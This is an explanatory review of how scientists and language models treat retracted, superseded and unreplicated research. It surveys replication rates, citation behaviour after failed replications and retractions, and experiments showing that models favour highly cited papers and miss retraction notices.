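# How language models weigh old, superseded and unreplicated research when summarizing a field

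## How do findings lose their standing, and how does a language model report them?

People now routinely ask language models, mostly through chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, what research has found on a question. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT whether reliable studies exist on how soy labels affect taste. The chatbot named one paper as the closest match and called it peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted the paper in April 2017.

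The *Journal of Sensory Studies* retracted a paper on soy labels by the food researcher Brian Wansink and S.-B. Park because of "major overlap" with an article that the two had published with others in 2000. The journal's *Retraction Statement* (2017) gives no other reason. There were separate grounds for caution about Wansink. In April 2017 an internal review at Cornell University concluded that he had made numerous mistakes, according to *Another retraction hits high-profile food researcher under fire* (2017) from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. None of this settles whether a soy label changes how food tastes. A finding's standing, meaning what has happened to it since publication, is evidence about its truth, but sometimes rather weak evidence.

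### What can happen to a finding after publication

A retraction is a formal notice, from a journal or the authors, that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Many journals follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an association of editors and publishers. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* lists COPE's grounds for retraction, which include fabricated or unreliable findings, plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review and unverifiable authorship. Several of these have little to do with whether the result is right. Journals also retract papers in batches, sometimes by the thousand, when they discover paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts). These batches sometimes include papers by authors who took no part in the fraud, as COPE's chair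 told Retraction Watch for *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, and since August 2025 COPE has advised editors to offer a fresh review before publishing the notice.

A retraction for faked data does not necessarily show that a paper's main claim is false. McIntosh and Agrawal also asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response. It recommended as the "one authoritative citation" a 2015 paper that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* had retracted in July 2024. According to the retraction notice for Kurtulus, Sakuishi and colleagues' *TIGIT predominantly regulates the immune response via regulatory T cells* (2024), an investigating panel concluded that two parts of the figures probably rest on fabricated or falsified data and a third on unreliable data, all from one author. Nobody raised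 a problem with the rest. The retraction therefore removes part of the support for the claim in the title but provides no evidence against it.

An expression of concern is a journal's notice that a paper may be unreliable. COPE recommends one when the doubts are credible but the editor cannot yet tell whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction. In 2026 *Science* attached such a notice to a 2024 article by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The three had reported inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset, and said that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and rough size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when Phelan summarized the notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research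 Article*. Even so, the finding is probably sound. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had obtained the same results in two independent experiments.

Other expressions of concern end in retraction. After a former student of the first author made new allegations, *The Lancet* issued one for a 2006 case report about a breastfed baby whose mother had taken codeine. The journal then retracted the report, as Retraction Watch's *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* recounts. In neither case could a reader have predicted the outcome from the notice alone.

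Corrections are milder. COPE reserves them for small errors that leave the conclusions standing and involve no misconduct. In November 2026, the US National Academies held back a report on how journals should correct errors because of small errors like these. Some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors, but the references were to real publications that supported the text, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). A corrected paper may still contain errors. When journals corrected some of Wansink's other papers in 2017, one of the critics who had found the errors told Retraction Watch that the corrections were themselves inaccurate.

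Journals issue all of these notices, but a finding's standing can also change because of new research. The basic tool is replication, a new study that tests an earlier claim with data the original researchers did not use. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. In 2016 a group of 23 laboratories tested the idea on about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. That counts heavily against the claim, but Baumeister objected that the laboratories had used a different task from his. Objections like this are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a very large replication project, gives the example of a 2009 American study that showed its participants President Obama. Someone who repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president,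 or the leader of the country the participants live in. The right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered, and researchers can get that wrong. A replication can also miss a real effect by chance or through poor design.

Most findings are never retested. The same project drew a sample of 3,900 papers and completed replications of 164 of them, about half of which held up on the usual statistical test. Other teams may have retested some of the rest. A finding that nobody has retested is unreplicated, which differs from having failed a replication. The original study is still the only evidence, and it may be good.

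A superseded finding was reasonable when published, but a better result or estimate has since replaced it. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter put the number of human chromosomes at 48, a fair reading of the material he had. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan prepared cells by a better method and counted 46. Painter's number was wrong and biologists stopped using it, but he had done nothing that called for a retraction.

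Expert guidance can also reverse. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that infants at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts before the age of three. A randomized trial in 2015 found that feeding peanut to such infants early sharply reduced peanut allergy, and American guidelines have recommended early feeding since 2017. Here the new evidence directly contradicted the old advice, but panels also change their recommendations because costs shift or better alternatives appear. In those cases, the older studies may be as accurate as ever.

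A finding's age alone is weak evidence of whether it still holds. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported in 1950 that smoking was associated with lung cancer, and the finding has only become firmer since. Researchers who want to know how firm a conclusion is look at the whole body of work rather than the age of one paper. The standard tool is the systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on a question by a stated method and judges it together. The reviewers decide beforehand which databases they will search and which studies qualify, then check each study for flaws, and often combine the results into one estimate. They may also grade the certainty of evidence, which is how far the studies as a whole support the conclusion. Medicine has formal schemes for this grading. Systematic reviews also go out of date, and flaws in the studies they include carry over into the review.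 COPE considers a review eligible for retraction if its conclusions rely on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted.

Journals attach retractions, expressions of concern and corrections to the paper itself, or at least they should. Painter's paper carries no such notice, and neither do the studies that led pediatricians to warn against peanuts. To learn that a finding has failed a replication or been replaced by a better one, a person or language model summarizing the field has to come across a later document.

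### How a finding reaches the answer

A model can report research from what it learned in training, from documents it retrieves, or from documents the user provides. Many products combine these sources in a single answer, and each source leads to mistakes about a finding's standing in a different way.

In a closed-book answer, the model works from its training alone. Training produces numerical weights, which contain no list of papers or record of their status. The model instead tends to repeat what its training text stated often. Each model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. In *Major COVID study that fueled vaccine skepticism retracted over ‘misinformation’*, Kovac reported in August 2026 on the retraction of a 2024 study. A model with a 2025 cutoff could have learned of the study, and even of the complaints from scientists who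 called it misleading at the time, but not of the retraction.

*NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying a story in *Nature*, gives the usual interval between publication and retraction as about 2.4 years, based on Retraction Watch's database. During that interval, other papers and news stories repeat the finding without a warning, and all of that can become training text.

The cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, because the soy paper's retraction is older than every version of ChatGPT. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models, all from 2025, had no internet access. GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 72B wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in 82%,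 84% and 88% of cases, respectively. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answers confidently without adequately accounting for later revisions or retractions. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate that readers may be unable to tell from an answer's tone that something is wrong.

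The obvious remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents from the web or a private collection and the model writes its answer from them. A deep research agent searches and reads repeatedly before it writes a long report. Retrieval gets around the training cutoff, since the system can fetch a notice from last week, but it can also fail in new ways. The search may return a copy of the paper from a university archive or an author's home page that nobody updated after the retraction. Many systems pass the model short passages instead of whole pages, so a retraction banner at the top of the journal's page can be left out. Even when the model receives both the article and the notice, it may report only the article. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, the web summary of that delayed November 2026 report, recommends that publishers link every notice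 to the affected article and make the status of papers freely available in a machine-readable form. That would help with notices but not with Painter's 48 chromosomes, where the system has to find the later paper and the model has to recognize that it replaces the earlier one.

Users also upload their own folders of articles, perhaps downloaded years ago, and ask for a summary. Mike Thelwall's team tested a version of this in 2025 with ChatGPT 4o-mini. They submitted the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious concerns, and asked it to grade each article's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The Swiss research magazine Horizons adds that 190 of the articles were rated "world leading" or "internationally excellent",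 or close to it.

This test is hard and somewhat unfair. An abstract normally doesn't show what happened to the paper after publication, and the team deliberately did not ask about retraction because, Thelwall said, an ordinary user would not. A human reviewer given the same text might do no better without looking the article up. Still, it would have been reasonable to expect the model to mention occasionally that its grade did not reflect the article's later history.

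### Four separate errors

A summary can be out of date in several ways. It may leave out newer papers, for example. Suppose a parent asks about infants and peanuts, and the model accurately describes some careful studies from the 1990s but omits the 2015 trial. The parent would be badly informed even if every sentence were true.

A model can also cite a retracted paper without saying that it was retracted. A summary may have good reason to cite such a paper, as a history of research on TIGIT might, but it should mention the retraction. This omission is harder to catch than an invented reference, because checking that the paper exists won't reveal it. The chatbot is "using a real paper, real material, to tell you something", as the medical researcher Weikuan Gu put it in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Gu's team asked ChatGPT, running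 on the GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Models can also call a sound paper retracted, but Thelwall found that this happens very rarely, in 28 cases among 34,070 articles when the models saw only titles and abstracts.

A summary can also word a claim too strongly, even when it chooses papers well and reports each one's status correctly. "Chatbots cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%" is stronger than "one study found an average reduction of 20%, and the journal is checking a corrected analysis". ChatGPT's reference to the "one authoritative citation" on TIGIT would have been too strong even if nothing had been wrong with the paper, because a single article from 2015 is unlikely to settle how a receptor regulates the immune response.

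Finally, a summary can be judged on whether its overall conclusion matches what the evidence now supports. It can do well on this and badly on the points above, or the reverse. A summary of smoking and lung cancer that included one retracted paper among dozens of good ones would have a status error but a correct conclusion. The opposite case is probably more dangerous, and a test that only counts missed retractions will not detect it. A model could flag every paper in Retraction Watch's database and still give parents the outdated advice to keep peanuts from a high-risk infant until the age of three.

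## Do scientists stop citing findings that have failed?

Language models learn about research mostly from what people have written about it, so scientists' own habits are a natural baseline. If researchers stop citing a finding once it fails, or at least mention the failure, a model trained on their papers could learn to do the same. In practice, researchers cite failed findings only slightly less than before and rarely mention the failure. How much this matters depends on how often findings fail.

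### How many findings hold up

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* provides the best recent estimate of how often findings in the social sciences replicate. The project, part of a program called SCORE run by the US defense research agency DARPA, retested 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology and economics to education and sociology. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) again gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. By the usual convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

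The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper. In this count, a paper with three claims, two of which replicated, adds two-thirds of a success. The two figures differ because some papers contributed several claims.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

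Some of the failed replications are likely to reflect real effects that are much smaller than the first study suggested, so these results don't mean that half of the original claims were false. The replications were large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported almost every time, but the true effects were probably often smaller. The median replication had a sample of 545, and a simple study of that size would get a significant result for a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

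Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the project retested only positive results. Chance affects every estimate, and one that chance has inflated is more likely to reach significance and so qualify for retesting. That luck doesn't carry over to the new study, so the new estimate tends to be smaller, an effect called regression to the mean. The project's own selection probably added only a little to this effect, because 89.6% of all the results in a subsample of 200 papers were significant anyway. Most of the selection had presumably happened earlier, when researchers and journals passed over null results.

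The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. The SCORE teams applied thirteen definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented pair of studies with the project's median values shows how the same data can give different answers. The original has 206 people and a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 people and a correlation of 0.10. The replication is statistically significant, so it succeeds on the usual test. The strictest definition requires the original estimate to fall inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the new data. Here that range is about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes 0.25, so the replication fails. The most generous definition counts a replication as successful if the pooled result of the two studies is significant. Here it easily is, partly because the original was already significant.

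The best definition depends on the purpose. Pooling suits someone who wants to know whether an effect exists, but only if the original study wasn't selected for its positive result, and published studies usually are. The strict definition suits someone who needs to know how large the effect is, although under it a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect than the original. It is harder to dispute that effects shrink, since the replication found a smaller effect in about 80% of the papers where the teams could compare sizes.

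### Do weak findings attract fewer citations?

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that papers that had failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than papers that had succeeded, or about 16 more per year. They counted Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019 for 80 papers from three earlier replication projects, which covered leading journals in psychology and economics as well as *Nature* and *Science*. A gap of 16 citations a year is large, given that recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* averaged around 40 a year at the time, and those in the top psychology journals between 3 and 6.

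Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would hold up, and they predicted the outcomes fairly well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they say they cannot test this with their data.

A statistics blog at Columbia University criticized the study in a post with the same title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). Part of the criticism concerned the press release, which said that such papers "are cited 153 times more" when the figure is actually a difference of 153 citations. Carol Ting, whose message prompted the post, raised the more serious objection, which was to sorting papers into two groups by whether one replication reached statistical significance. A paper whose replication narrowly misses the threshold gets the same label as one whose replication finds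 no trace of an effect, and a second replication could reverse the label.

When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of a yes-or-no label, the link between failed replication and higher citations became weaker and narrowly missed significance. They also acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant within psychology alone. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine-learning model to estimate replicability across the field and found no relation between a paper's estimated replicability and its citations. They did find that papers with more media attention were more likely to fail. It is doubtful that failing papers generally attract more citations, but there is no sign that they attract fewer, so citation counts are probably almost no help in picking out reliable psychology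 papers.

### What happens after a failed replication

Failed replications seem to have little effect on how often scientists cite the original findings. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles that selective psychology journals published in 2008 and that a large project tried to replicate in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

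These results may make scientists look worse than they are. The 2015 project reported all its replications in one famous article, and most readers remember the overall success rate rather than the result for any particular study. Someone citing one of the original papers could easily have known about the project without knowing that it covered that paper.

This excuse is weaker for the cases in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021). The paper examines four prominent psychological effects that groups of laboratories had retested with samples 23 to 211 times larger than the originals, finding almost nothing each time. One was ego depletion, Baumeister's claim about self-control. Another was facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression changes how they feel. In the original 1988 experiment, people rated cartoons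 as funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. The other two were the claims that a glimpse of the American flag or of money shifts people's attitudes.

Hardwicke's team read 604 articles that cited the original studies and judged whether each used them to support the effect. For facial feedback, favorable citations fell from 88% the year before the replication to 78% in the years after it, and unfavorable ones rose from 0% to 7%. For Baumeister's 1998 paper on ego depletion, the favorable share barely changed, from 79% to 77%. The paper was also cited about as often in 2019 (199 times) as in 2015 (191 times).

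Some of this can be defended, since proponents of both effects have argued that the replications were flawed. A researcher who still believes in ego depletion after reading the 23-laboratory study isn't necessarily unreasonable, but should at least mention it. Most didn't. Only 20% of the articles that cited Baumeister's paper in 2017 also cited the replication, and only 18% did in 2019. For facial feedback, the share rose from 13% to 41%. Among the 60 articles that cited both studies and still sided with the original, about half gave a reason, usually that the replication had differed from the original in some important way. Very few of the articles with such arguments came from the original authors, so most weren't written by people defending their own work.

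The one exception was a little-known 2014 study from which the laboratories had adapted their ego-depletion task. More than 88% of the articles that cited it also cited the replication. Only 36 articles had cited the 2014 study by the end of 2019, and presumably nearly everyone who knew about it was already following the debate. The famous 1998 paper had nearly 2,000 citations, many of them likely from people who wanted a quick reference for a familiar idea. If that's right, failed replications are least visible around the best-known findings.

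Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked around 2,000 later citations of papers that had failed to replicate. They used a broader definition of acknowledgment, counting any mention of the failure or of mixed evidence from elsewhere, but only 12% of the citations met it.

The largest study of its kind, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), provides the most encouraging evidence. It compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall as a paper ages. The papers received an estimated 21 or so citations a year after the failure, compared with the 24 otherwise expected, a 14% drop that grew with time. The immediate drop disappeared in one of the alternative analyses, but the gradual decline appeared in all of them.

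Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully, so part of the decline may reflect psychologists' growing distrust of older, smaller studies in general. They also didn't separate favorable citations from critical ones, so favorable citations may have fallen by more than 14%. Their estimate is not far from von Hippel's, whose sample may have been too small to distinguish a modest decline from zero. Psychologists seem to respond to failed replications, but slowly, and a paper that fails to replicate still keeps about six-sevenths of its citations.

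### Medicine

Medicine offers a somewhat different test because later trials are often larger and better designed than the early studies, so they can settle a question more firmly. In *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), Ioannidis examined clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of the 45 that claimed a treatment worked, later research contradicted 16%, found weaker effects for another 16%, and confirmed 44%. The remaining 24% had gone unchallenged. Five of the six studies that had not randomly assigned patients to treatments were contradicted or had overstated the effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomized trials.

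Ioannidis compared the highly cited studies with less cited ones from the same journals and found that later research had refuted a similar share of both. Being highly cited therefore doesn't seem to explain the refutations.

More recent medical research seems to hold up better. da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, applied a similar approach to 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each. They looked for later evidence that was at least as large or came from a stronger design. They found it for only 24 studies, of which 20 held up, and the original effects were hardly inflated on average. The sample is narrow, since nearly all of the studies were randomized trials and 80 of the 89 came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the later evidence also came from pooled analyses that usually included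 the original study, which makes agreement more likely. Still, thousands of citations may well be a decent sign that a large modern drug trial is reliable, though they are a poor sign for a psychology experiment.

Scientists can keep citing a famous medical claim favorably for years after other studies contradict it. In 1993, two large epidemiological studies suggested that people who took vitamin E had less heart disease. The researchers had only observed who took the vitamin, and people who take vitamins tend to be healthier in other ways. Large randomized trials later found no such benefit. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni and colleagues (2007) sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies in 1997 (before the main contradicting evidence), 2001 (soon after it) and 2005 (well after it). Half of the 2005 articles were still favorable. The team also found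 that about 60% of articles citing two other contradicted claims, that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that estrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease, were favorable in 2006.

### Citations after retraction

A retraction comes with a formal notice, so it should be much harder to overlook than a failed replication. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They searched the full text of about two million open-access articles for sentences that cited those papers after the calendar year of the retraction. Of the 13,252 sentences they found, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

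This count might be slightly too low, because Hsiao and Schneider searched for words like "retracted" and "withdrawn" near the citation, or for a reference to the retraction notice, and would have missed acknowledgments worded differently. But if an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted every sentence in which it cited the paper, which would raise the count. Articles cited retracted papers in much the same places as before the retraction, mostly in introductions and discussions, where authors lay out what is known. Most of these authors seem not to have known about the retractions.

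Scientists are evidently more likely to mention a retraction when the paper is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier work includes a study of Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal fully retracted in 2010. Between 2011 and 2018, 72% of citations to Wakefield's paper mentioned the retraction. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the figure was close to half.

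Retraction appears to reduce how often people cite a paper. Hsiao and Schneider cite a comparison of 250 biomedical papers over equally long periods before and after retraction, in which citations fell for 240. Some would have fallen anyway as the papers aged, but this is still a far clearer response than any seen after failed replications. Raw counts can obscure the effect. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) reports that 238 of 792 retracted articles (30%) received more citations after retraction than before, but a paper retracted a year after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

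The Retraction Watch Database, the largest public record of retractions, held more than 60,000 by late 2025, and the total has kept growing by thousands a year. That is still few compared with the tens of millions of papers in print. Most findings that fail a replication will never appear in the database.

### What a model that copied scientists would get wrong

If a model cited each finding as often and as favorably as scientists do, with the same caveats, it would usually present the 1998 study as support when asked about ego depletion, and would mention the 23-laboratory replication about one time in five. It would mention a typical retraction about one time in twenty. But it would handle Wakefield's retracted paper well, so anyone who checked it with a few infamous retractions would trust it too much.

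A language model's most common error would probably be to overstate the size of effects. When scientists cite an original study for an effect size, they repeat a number that is likely to be too high, even for findings that hold up. In the three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy drew on, the effects that replicated were about 75% as large as first reported. A model that repeats the original numbers could therefore exaggerate most findings even if it named only real, unretracted and successfully replicated ones. It would also be slow to reflect failed replications, because citations decline only gradually after a failure.

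Real models don't copy citation practice this closely, because they also train on textbooks, news stories and replication reports. How often a claim appears across all the training text may matter more than how any one article treats it. A model could in principle do better than its sources by connecting a replication report with the hundreds of papers that cite the original finding without mentioning the replication. Experts who bet on replications had doubts that rarely affected what scientists cited, so there is room to improve on what scientists write down.

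## Do language models favour famous and older papers?

Scientists cite famous papers heavily, so a model that copied them would too. Several experiments suggest that models go further and favor highly cited papers over equally relevant ones, a form of citation bias. Results conflict on whether models also favor older papers, largely because the studies use different tasks and count different references.

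### Filling a gap in someone else's paper

Liu, Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Citing Less Critically* (2026). They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that language models come from, and found 63,944 places where the papers cited other work. They removed the citing sentence at each place and asked a model to reconstruct it. They gave the model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. The model had to write a sentence citing that many real papers.

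The team tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude-3.5-Haiku. The newest date from late 2025, and later models have since overtaken them all. The models worked without search, and their training data ended before the 1,746 papers came out, so they couldn't have memorized the missing sentences.

Another model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, then labeled the purpose of every original and replacement sentence, without seeing the titles of the cited papers. It labeled a sentence as supporting if the cited work served as evidence or as a method the authors follow, and as contrasting if the work was presented as a rival approach, a contradictory finding or something the authors improve on. It labeled all other sentences as mentions. Finally, the team looked up the age and citation count of each cited paper in Dimensions, a database of publications.

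When citing for the same purpose, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers the authors chose. The ratio was highest in supporting sentences, at 4.45 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 3.6 for GPT-5.1. It was much lower in contrasting sentences, where Qwen2.5-72B and Claude-3.5-Haiku chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

The models chose older papers than the authors did mainly in sentences contrasting the authors' work with someone else's, where the gap was 1.6 to 3.3 years depending on the model. The papers the authors themselves cited in these sentences were 2.25 years old on average, compared with about three years for citations serving other purposes, and were also the least cited.

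These figures compare sentences with the same purpose within a paper, even if they fill different gaps. The models wrote supporting sentences in places where the authors had not, so part of the difference may come from the places rather than from the choice of paper.

### When criticism becomes endorsement

The models' replacement sentences were also less critical. Between 11% and 17% of them were contrasting, compared with 19% of the authors' sentences. When the authors had written a contrasting sentence, the models' replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and was supporting in 12.5% to 31%. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, happened in 4% to 8% of cases.

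One of the gaps came from a paper on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. The paper stated that language models fail at a practical form of it, and cited a 2024 paper. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a 2023 paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and wrote that recent work had shown such abilities. A reader of the new version would get roughly the opposite impression of the evidence.

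Most cases are probably less dramatic, because "contrasting" includes many mild sentences. One of the team's examples says only that a group of methods is more efficient than the alternatives. It counts as contrasting because the next sentence discusses the methods' limits.

The experiment also didn't compare the models with people doing the same task. The models had to guess from two neighboring sentences what the authors wanted to argue, and an expert who had to guess might also have written something milder. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract for 600 of the gaps, its share of contrasting sentences stayed at 10% to 11%. This makes lack of context a less likely explanation, but a comparison with people would still be a better test.

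GPT-5.1 made some use of the surrounding text, since it endorsed less often where the authors had been critical. It turned 29% of contrasting sentences into supporting ones, while 41% of all its sentences were supporting.

The change in tone doesn't seem to be caused by the model that did the labeling. Three people labeled a sample of the same sentences, and by majority vote the contrasting share fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, while the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%. Live web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's tone. The team did not report whether search changed the fame or age of the papers GPT-5.1 cited.

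### Asking for a list of references

Earlier experiments also found a preference for famous papers. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine-learning papers with the citations masked, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references. The gap remained when the team compared references from the same period or the same venue, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

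*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up covering all fields of research. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, authors, venue, year and abstract of 10,000 journal articles from 1999 to 2021, and asked it to suggest as many references as each article had. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, around 90% were among the most-cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were in the most-cited 1%, more than twice the share among the articles' own references. The suggestions were about as close in topic to each article as its own references were, so GPT-4o wasn't just listing famous papers at random.

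*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) audited ten smaller and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models suggested papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Among the references Naser could confirm as real, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models. Naser puts the typical median in these fields at 50 to 100.

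That comparison is weak evidence of bias, because one prompt asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic and the other for the most significant recent advances. A human expert would answer both with well-known work. Naser also gives no source for the range of 50 to 100. Some other prompts asked the models to choose from a supplied list, and the audit appears to pool these answers with the rest. The overall fabrication rate it reports is about 42%, lower than the 55% and 74% for the two open-ended prompts.

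Citation counts are so uneven that the choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to favour famous papers. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of automated literature reviews, the references in the human-written examples had a median of 31 citations but a mean of 478. A model whose typical reference had 300 citations would appear to favour famous papers more than the human writers did if compared with the median, but less if compared with the mean. Experiments that compare a model's choices with the references of the same papers avoid the worst of this problem, so they are better evidence.

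### Do famous papers just survive the checking?

All of these studies can count citations only for references that exist. A model might get an obscure paper's title slightly wrong, and researchers would then discard the reference, whereas it gets famous titles right because they appear so often in its training data. The references left after checking would look biased towards famous papers even if the model's original choices matched those of scientists.

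This clearly happens to some extent. In the machine-learning experiment, GPT-4 tended to invent references where the authors had cited little-known papers. Liu's team also excluded all references that had no match in Dimensions, and many of these were real papers. Of 100 unmatched references from GPT-5.1, 51 were real works with garbled titles and another 21 had exact titles that the matching had missed. Of 100 from Claude-3.5-Haiku, 73 were invented. Counting how often the real papers behind the garbled titles have been cited would directly test the objection.

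Losing obscure papers during checking can't explain the whole gap in citation counts. The strongest evidence for this comes from the 10,000-article study. If an article had 30 references and GPT-4o produced 12 real ones, Algaba and colleagues compared those 12 with the 12 most cited of the article's own references. If GPT-4o had aimed for the same mix of papers as the article's authors, and checking had removed all but the most famous, the two groups should have had similar citation counts. GPT-4o's references still had a higher median citation count.

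Naser's audit gives weaker evidence that lost references don't cause the bias. If they did, models that fabricate less should look less biased, because more of their obscure references would survive. The audit found roughly the reverse. The two GPT-5 models fabricated least, and their references had the highest median citation counts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated most and had nearly the lowest. Perhaps the more accurate models fabricate less partly because they mostly cite papers whose details they can reproduce reliably, which would still be a preference for famous papers.

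In the earlier experiment, Algaba and colleagues also told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements. The share of real references rose to about 86%, and the new ones were just as highly cited. This isn't conclusive, because a newly corrected model may default to a famous paper as the safe choice. But the procedure is probably close to what a careful user does when checking a list and asking for corrections.

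Another way around the problem is to give models a list of real papers to choose from, so that they don't have to recall any. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models 30 papers at a time, drawn at random from a set of 120. The models concentrated their citations on a few papers and ignored others far more than chance would predict. Experts who completed 53 of the same tasks showed no comparable effect. The papers the models favored need not have been famous, so this isn't direct evidence of fame bias. It does show that models can favor a narrower set of papers than experts do, even when choosing from a supplied list.

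Survivorship probably inflates the measured bias, perhaps by a lot for models that invent most of their references. But someone who reads only the references they can verify misses the obscure papers whether the model omitted them or garbled their titles.

### Are the papers really older?

In the machine-learning experiment by Algaba's group, GPT-4's real references were older than the authors' references. In the group's 10,000-article study, GPT-4o's real references had the same median publication year as the authors'. They included fewer papers from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the most recent years. According to the abstract of the second study, GPT-4o favours more recent references, which seems to contradict the first study, but this preference comes from references that do not exist.

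Invented references had later dates than real ones in both studies. The same was true in Naser's audit, where confirmed references were 11.7 years old on average and unconfirmed ones 10.5. Counting every reference a model lists therefore makes the model look more up to date than counting only real papers does.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from knowledge cutoffs. Liu's team used papers from 2025, and the machine-learning experiment used papers published after GPT-4's cutoff, so their authors could cite work that the models had never seen. This matters most in fast-moving fields. Authors in natural language processing typically cite papers two or three years old, so a model whose training data ends a year too early misses a good part of what they would cite. In the larger study, the articles dated from 2021 or earlier, well before GPT-4o's training data ended, and the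 difference in median age disappeared.

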